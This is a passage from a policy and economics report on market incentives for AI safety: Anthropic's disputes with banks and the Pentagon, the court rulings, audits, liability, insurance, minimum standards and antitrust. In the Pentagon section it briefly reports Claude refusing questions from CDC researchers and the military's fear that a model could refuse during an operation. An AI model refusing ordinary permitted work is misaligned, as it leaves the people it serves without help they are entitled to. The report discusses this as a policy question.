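Anthropic and its customers both wanted much of what the monitoring provides. A stolen key can put the bank's own systems at risk as well as outsiders, and Anthropic says businesses wanted help monitoring their AI agents. According to Help Net Security, customers objected to who did the reviewing rather than to the review itself. Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, and it told Bloomberg that the cost of storage would be "immaterial" compared with customers' other cloud bills.

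More than 100 large customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, also helped design an alternative to Anthropic's data retention policy. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's head of the Americas told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on it. A small bookkeeping company that disliked the policy could only have switched models, with no assurance that anyone would notice.

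Anthropic announced the replacement 13 days after OpenAI previewed its own system, but Anthropic must have started work before that preview, because eight members of a banking security group had already worked with it for months by the time of the announcement. OpenAI's preview may have persuaded Anthropic to offer the temporary exemption instead of making customers wait.

### Two limits on military use

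The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Claude widely when its dispute with Anthropic began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

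Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual bans and couldn't see how the military used Claude, so the protection they gave the public depended on the military honoring them.

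In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control. He also said AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, so a ban on unlawful surveillance wouldn't be enough. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

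The department argued that it should decide, within the law, how to fight wars, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also worried that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation, which could cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited two incidents as evidence: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

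Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose Anthropic had banned, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans would have had little practical effect at the time. The Pentagon was objecting to the principle that a supplier could impose them, and future governments might want those uses.

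### Beyond cancelling the contract

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

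Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, including non-military business. The department issued formal designations under two laws in early March.

Read literally, Hegseth's ban threatened almost everything Anthropic depended on, because it would have barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have defence contracts, and they supply most of Anthropic's rented computing power and bring in nearly half its revenue. A commercial customer can withdraw its own business, but it can't make a company's suppliers and other customers do the same.

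Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because each law required a different route, and the courts reached different results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law about risks from an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Let the designation stand on 8 April while the case continued |
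| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the government by two to one, on 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against this designation and the wider measures | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin in California accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but objected to the wider penalties. She also noted that the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since it had threatened to declare Claude essential, kept negotiating after the ban and later discussed using Mythos.

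The D.C. Circuit majority held that the government didn't need to show any bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government has since urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Full courts rarely rehear cases, so this is far from certain.

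### How much did refusing cost?

The remaining designation is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. It lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from work on department contracts, and contractors have to remove those products only after a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

In practice, the designation may also cost Anthropic sales unrelated to military work. Suppose an engineering company spends $20 million a year on Claude, $1 million of it on military projects. The designation could directly cost Anthropic that $1 million. But the company might also have to track every indirect use of Claude and certify that none involves military work. It may decide that using another model for everything is simpler, and Anthropic would then lose all $20 million. *Supply Chain Risk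 Designation Upheld* (2026), from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises such contractors, says that whether the restrictions reach ordinary administrative work will vary from case to case.

Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the company's prospectus as described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. That share might have been somewhat higher without the ban, but the military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. If the dispute drove away other customers who provide 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $670 million a year at its third-quarter revenue rate, nearly seven times the agreement's maximum annual value.

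Early in the D.C. case, Anthropic presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It was seeking emergency relief, so it had every reason to stress the danger. The judges called this a "relatively contained risk" to one company. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether its losses have been that large. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, which rules out a commercial disaster, but revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

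A government customer can also harm a supplier through its powers as a regulator. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Anthropic turned both models off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. It isn't clear that the restrictions were related to the military dispute. The shutdown also makes it even harder to work out how many Fable customers Anthropic lost over data retention.

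### What rivals accepted

In January Hegseth had ordered every AI contract with the department to include an "any lawful use" clause, so rivals that wanted new military work had to accept one. xAI had reportedly agreed to such terms before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI said its agreement also contained limits. The wording it published allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic's contractual bans didn't rely on such safeguards. The main difference is that Anthropic wanted its ban on autonomous weapons to apply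 even where the law allowed them.

OpenAI's decision annoyed some of its customers. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by about half that day, and it soon became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. This is some of the clearest evidence that consumers respond to a developer's stance on external safety. But it covers only a few days of publicity and doesn't measure lasting sales. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many people who downloaded Claude probably never paid for it. Some users may also have been protesting against Trump rather than expressing a view about AI.

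Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. If such employees are willing to change jobs, refusing to remove a safeguard could help a company recruit, even when it loses a customer as a result.

### Leaving a supplier and isolating it

The banks and the military both had other suppliers. The banks could threaten only to move their own spending to OpenAI or to an older Claude model. The military spent far less, but the government could threaten Anthropic's revenue from its other customers.

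In the earlier bargaining examples, a distributor's strongest threat was to stop dealing with the developer. Suppose a developer earns $100 million from its other customers and $1 million from the government, and believes that keeping a restriction is worth $3 million in reputation and recruitment. If the government can only cancel its own contract, refusing to drop the restriction costs the developer $1 million, so it keeps the restriction. If the government can also drive away 5% of the developer's other business, refusing costs $6 million, and a developer that cares only about profit gives in.

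Anthropic didn't give in, which suggests that it cared about more than profit, or that it valued its reputation for keeping such limits very highly. Another developer might not have done the same. OpenAI and xAI both accepted some version of the department's terms without facing a ban that threatened their other business.

Compromise was also easier in the dispute with the banks than in the one with the Pentagon. The banks could hold the data while Anthropic's software searched it, so each side got most of what it wanted. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who had the final say over lawful uses, and that authority is harder to share.

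We know about these disputes because the safeguards appeared in contracts and the arguments became public. A developer might also drop a safeguard after a private phone call from its largest customer, or never propose it because it expects an objection. Two cases involving one unusual company are therefore not enough to estimate how often large customers weaken safety measures. They also provide little evidence about safeguards that customers can't see, such as protection against an expert who patiently seeks help with a weapon.

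The D.C. ruling, if it stands, could discourage other developers from proposing limits at all. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. The government has no reason to use the law against a developer that never asks for restrictions.

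## Can audits, liability, standards or competition law make safety worth supplying?

Markets can supply too little safety because customers can't check it, because it often protects people who aren't customers, and because a developer that pays for it can lose business to one that doesn't. Audits can give customers safety information they can't get themselves. Liability makes a developer pay when its model harms someone, whether or not that person is a customer. Minimum standards stop rivals from undercutting a careful developer by dropping a safeguard. Competition law influences how many developers and distributors there are, and limits what rivals may agree to do.

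### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants, but few diners saw the scores. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that after the grades were introduced, inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The fall was too large to be explained only by diners moving to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

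Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later challenged the finding that restaurant grades improved health in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began. When the outbreak ended, illness also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may therefore have raised scores without making diners healthier. Anyone who introduces grades for AI models should check whether harmful incidents become rarer, as well as whether test results improve.

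Grades are most promising for private safety, meaning safety that protects the customers themselves, because customers then have their own reasons to avoid a developer with a bad grade. They have less reason to avoid a developer that gets a C for how reliably its models refuse to help with weapons, so a regulator or court would have to act on that grade.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

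Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, but rechecks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

An auditor that depends on a developer for work can gain by hiding a serious failure. Suppose the auditor earns $1 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the work for five years unless it reports such a failure. A false pass protects $5 million in fees. If outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing the false pass, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million of other business, the expected penalty is only $500,000. If a regulator assigned the work, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting the failure.

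Competition between auditors may not improve audits. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Companies pay these agencies to rate their bonds. As Fitch gained market share, the established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this, finding no significant effect once they allowed for other differences between industries. Competition could still plausibly inflate ratings, because an agency can win clients by being generous, as New York's vehicle testers did.

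Auditors of frontier AI may be under even more pressure, because so few developers hire them. An auditor with six equal-sized clients would lose a sixth of its revenue if one left. Large developers therefore have buyer power over their auditors.

### What Illinois requires

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

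Illinois's AI safety law requires developers to hire their own auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This gives developers the same power over auditors that Gujarat's plants had before the experiment.

The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year, and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident to state officials within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

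Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. But an audit that checks whether a developer kept its own promises can reward it for promising less. A developer that promises to run 300,000 tests on each model and runs 290,000 fails, while one that promises 1,000 and runs them all passes.

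Such audits are better at catching broken promises. In the earlier example, a developer needed a margin of 56 cents to keep a 5-cent safeguard when customers had a 1% chance each quarter of discovering its absence. If audits raised that chance to 50% a year, or about 16% a quarter, a margin of about 3.5 cents would be enough. This holds only if customers hear about a failed audit and leave. An audit that only the developer and the state see can't have this effect unless the state imposes a penalty.

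California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose their certifier, certifiers would have reason to be lenient, and lenient certification would also weaken the incentive for safety that liability provides. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Auditors with a public record have more to lose from passing a model that should fail, though developers could still choose and pay them.

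The federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked President Trump to publish the framework. While such a framework remains confidential, customers can't tell what a review involves, so a review gives them little reason to prefer a model.

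### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss the removal of a safeguard if the developer restores it before the auditors arrive. Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, continuous access to a developer's systems, training and safety practices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likens this access to an employee's. The evaluators could also examine how a developer uses its models internally, where no outside customer asks for safeguards.

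METR has said it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it depends on them for access. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit evaluators are voluntary, so either company could restrict access for an evaluator that embarrassed it. These promises would be more useful to customers if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval and disclose any attempt to restrict their access.

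The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies a similar idea to more companies. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, and bring in an external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

The external reviewers are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. As with the Illinois audits, a developer could pass with weak controls that work as planned. The results go to the company's own board, so customers may learn nothing from them.

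The accord does contain a public promise from each company, so a board member who finds that no external audit has taken place can point to the chief executive's signature. The companies also agreed to develop common standards, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law later.

### When the developer pays for the harm

Liability can reward a developer for safety that customers never notice. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 cents per task and prevents an average of 20 cents of harm. A developer that must pay for that harm saves 15 cents per task by adding the safeguard. Courts need to trace the harm only after it happens. But if they trace just one case in ten, the developer expects to pay only 2 cents per task without the safeguard, so skipping it is cheaper.

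Even partial liability can strengthen a developer's reputational incentive to keep a safeguard. In the earlier example, where customers had a 5% chance each quarter of discovering that a safeguard was missing, the developer needed a margin of 11 cents to keep the safeguard. If the safeguard also saves 3 cents in expected damages, the required margin falls to about 4.4 cents.

Chen and Hua (2017) studied this combination of reputation and liability in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*. When competing products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns less, so the law has to impose more liability to make up for it. Adding competitors can raise or lower the best level of liability, because each firm gains less from its reputation but also sells less, and so saves less by cutting its spending on safety. Chen and Hua also warned that full compensation can make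 customers careless. For example, a bookkeeping company that could recover every loss would have less reason to check its AI assistant's work.

The type of liability matters too. Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its product causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) compares these rules when customers underestimate a product's dangers.

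Suppose 1,000 customers value a model at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10 a month. Serving each customer costs $2, and even a careful developer's model causes each an average of $2 of harm, which they ignore. So the model is worth selling only to the 600 customers who value it at more than $4.

| Market | Liability rule | Price | Customers | Monthly benefit after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
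| Many competing sellers | Strict liability | $4 | 600 | $1,800 |
| Many competing sellers | Negligence | $2 | 800 | $1,600 |
| One seller | Strict liability | $7 | 300 | $1,350 |
| One seller | Negligence | $6 | 400 | $1,600 |

With many sellers, strict liability raises the price to include the harm, and the right number of people buy. A monopolist already charges too much, and strict liability makes it charge more. Negligence works better in that case because customers who underestimate the risk buy more, which partly offsets the sales lost to the high price. But negligence is hard to apply to frontier AI because a court has to decide what reasonable care is in an industry whose methods change every few months. Published frameworks and audit reports could give the court something to compare a developer's conduct with.

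Developers can't pay more in damages than they own, which Shavell (1986) called the judgment proof problem. If a safeguard cost $50 million a year and reduced the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would prevent an average of $900 million of harm a year. A developer with $100 billion of assets would add the safeguard because it would save $90 million a year in expected damages. One with $1 billion would save only $900,000 a year, so it wouldn't.

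Liability can therefore put the richer, more careful developer at a disadvantage, because its smaller rival saves $50 million a year. Liability may also do little to deter a developer that publishes its weights abroad and has few assets that an American court can reach.

### What insurers require and exclude

If developers had to buy insurance, victims could recover more than the developer's own assets would cover. The insurer would be risking its own money, so it would have reason to hire a demanding auditor and charge careless developers more.

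Many insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. A company that buys such a policy bears the excluded losses itself, which gives it more reason to choose a safe model but makes compensation less certain for anyone harmed.

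Some newer insurers cover AI if it passes their tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, which addresses problems such as data leaks and attempts to bypass safeguards. This gives application companies a financial reason to improve private safety. But insurers can estimate the cost of ordinary leaks much better than the cost of a disaster that has never happened.

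The American nuclear industry has one way to cover larger losses. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would fall far short of covering a $1 trillion loss, but it would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, since each would help pay for its rivals' disasters.

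### A minimum for every developer

A minimum standard doesn't depend on a victim winning a lawsuit. In the earlier example with two sellers, the cheaper one kept its quality low to avoid a price war. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, asked what happens if the government sets a minimum quality. In Ronnen's model, unlike in that example, a better product costs more to develop.

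Suppose the customer who values quality most would pay $4 a month for each point of it, the amounts other customers would pay are spread evenly between $0 and $4, and development costs rise with the square of quality. The model then gives these results.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 8 | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the better product | 25.3 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Quality of the cheaper product | 4.8 | 8.0 | Seller leaves |
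| Price of the better product | $43 | $39 | $50 |
| Price of the cheaper product | $4.10 | $6.00 | None |
| Share of customers who buy | 79% | 81% | 50% |

A minimum quality of 8 forces the seller of the cheaper product to improve it. The seller of the better product also raises its quality a little to stay ahead, but the gap narrows, so the two compete harder on price. The cheaper product's price rises, but customers pay less for each point of its quality. All customers who buy are better off, while profit falls by 22% for the seller of the better product and by 44% for its rival.

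A minimum of 10 is too high, because the cheaper seller can no longer cover its development costs and leaves the market. The remaining seller then raises its price, slightly lowers its quality and loses more than a third of the market's customers. To set a useful minimum, a regulator therefore needs to know how high a minimum the cheaper seller can afford to meet.

The benefit Ronnen found from a minimum standard depends on customers seeing quality and being willing to pay for it. For external safety, a minimum standard can work without those conditions, so it suits refusals and other safeguards that customers dislike better than a grade does. Who has to meet the standard also matters. Tsoy found that minimum standards don't reduce total safety, while Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard can reduce it if it lets the developer leave the safety work to an application company.

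The usual objection is that compliance favours large companies. If testing, records and audits cost $10 million a year, they would take up about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold makes it easier for newcomers to compete, but it exempts some of the companies that liability deters least from those duties. A threshold based only on a model's capability would cover these companies, but it would discourage some newcomers from entering the market.

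### Fewer developers or open markets?

Some theory supports having only a few developers. In most race models, extra rivals increase the danger, and concern for its reputation keeps a developer honest only if it earns a healthy profit margin. Inspectors can also watch five companies more closely than fifty.

However, governments may struggle to keep the number of developers small. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the best model is enormously expensive to train but cheap to match six months later. They also think developers now improve their models mainly by building virtual environments for them to practise in, so having more users and data is less of an advantage than it once was.

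Goldstein and Salib oppose new controls on AI companies' prices and quality because some market power can encourage innovation. But innovation also produces dangerous capabilities, so this is not an argument for safety. In one future they describe, AI companies have huge revenues but very thin margins. A developer in that future would have little profit to lose by breaking a safety promise, so safety would have to depend more on liability and standards.

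Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues for open markets because nearly identical models from a few developers would share the same weaknesses. For example, if every hospital used one model, an attacker who found a way around its safeguards could threaten all of them. If hospitals were spread evenly across five quite different models, the same attack would reach only a fifth of them, though the attacker would have five models to try.

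Corrigan also describes how AT&T's telephone monopoly funded research at Bell Labs, but the company kept inventions such as the answering machine off the market because they might have hurt its business. A dominant AI developer could similarly afford more safety research than its rivals but decline to use a technique that made its product less attractive.

Concentration could also be dangerous in itself. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI becomes able to do any intellectual work, the few companies that control it could gain great political as well as economic power. A policy that reduced the number of developers to prevent accidents would increase that risk.

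Competition authorities can influence the number of developers by blocking mergers, but large companies have also absorbed rivals by hiring most of their staff and licensing their technology. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of America's two competition authorities, is examining whether companies should have to report such deals as mergers.

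### When rivals may agree on safety

Each developer can lawfully decide on its own to slow down or add a safeguard. Agreements between rivals are riskier because the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

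Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Department of Justice that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. The table applies the article's reasoning to AI.

| What developers do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share details of attacks, vulnerabilities or defences | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and business plans |
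| Test models together | Usually low, if the project is narrow and necessary for safety |
| Agree on technical standards | Depends on whether the standards restrict products or exclude rivals |
| Agree on release dates, training budgets or the pace of development | High |

An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. A court might reject a safety defense for the same reason if AI developers agreed to release fewer models.

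Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so their requests may since have grown. But according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already worked together on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

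Officials have been unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted to protect themselves from challengers. Stanley Woodward, then overseeing competition cases at the Department of Justice, invited developers to bring specific concerns to him. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Most of the unnamed competition lawyers and economists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, though its experts' views didn't especially favor the largest AI companies.

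Guidance would not protect developers from private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. Their main evidence is that rival executives publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

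Antitrust plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that any slowdown in AI development harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar problem in a case about Google's search engine, in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. But even a weak lawsuit can make developers cautious, because American courts can award successful plaintiffs three times their losses.

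The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers companies partial protection from antitrust suits. If they notify the government of a joint research project, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, and courts must weigh the project's benefits. This could help developers study safety together, but Holland & Knight warns that it wouldn't fully protect an agreement to slow down.

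A law could set a common pace without any agreement between rivals. Developers could campaign for it together, since American competition law generally protects joint lobbying. The White House accord isn't such a law, and its signatories still have to avoid agreeing to restrict competition when they meet to develop standards.

### Limiting distributors' power

Competition law can also stop a distributor from using its position to favour its own models or claim too much of the reward for a safer one. Corrigan recommends more competition among suppliers of computing power and open distribution for AI products. The best remedy depends on how the distributor uses its power:

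- If it pays to be the only assistant on a phone, a court can ban exclusive deals. The 2025 judgment in the Google search case did this for several products, including the Gemini app. Both sides have appealed.
- If it gives its own products better placement, a court can require equal treatment. In September 2026 a judge banned some forms of favouritism in Google's advertising business and ordered six years of monitoring, though she declined to break the business up.
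- If customers can't afford to move their data to another cloud, regulators can limit the charges. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud companies must stop charging customers for switching in January 2027.

A ban on favouritism could stop AWS from steering Bedrock customers from Claude to Nova. An American court might not be able to impose one, because it would generally have to find that AWS unlawfully gained or kept a monopoly, and AWS has less than a third of the cloud market. Under its Digital Markets Act, the EU can impose duties on large platforms without first finding that they broke the law. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether that act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and aimed to finish within a year.

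Rules of this kind can be slow to work. Mayer Brown reports that 56 formal requests to make other companies' products work with one mobile platform had produced no working technical solutions.

Weaker distributors would let developers keep more of the reward for private safety, but they would also make some safeguards harder to enforce. Apple had leverage when it rejected xAI's first attempt to fix Grok because iPhone users had few other ways to install the app. If they could easily get it from a rival store with looser rules, Apple would have less leverage. A regulator that opens phones to other app stores could prevent this by applying the same minimum safety rules to every store.
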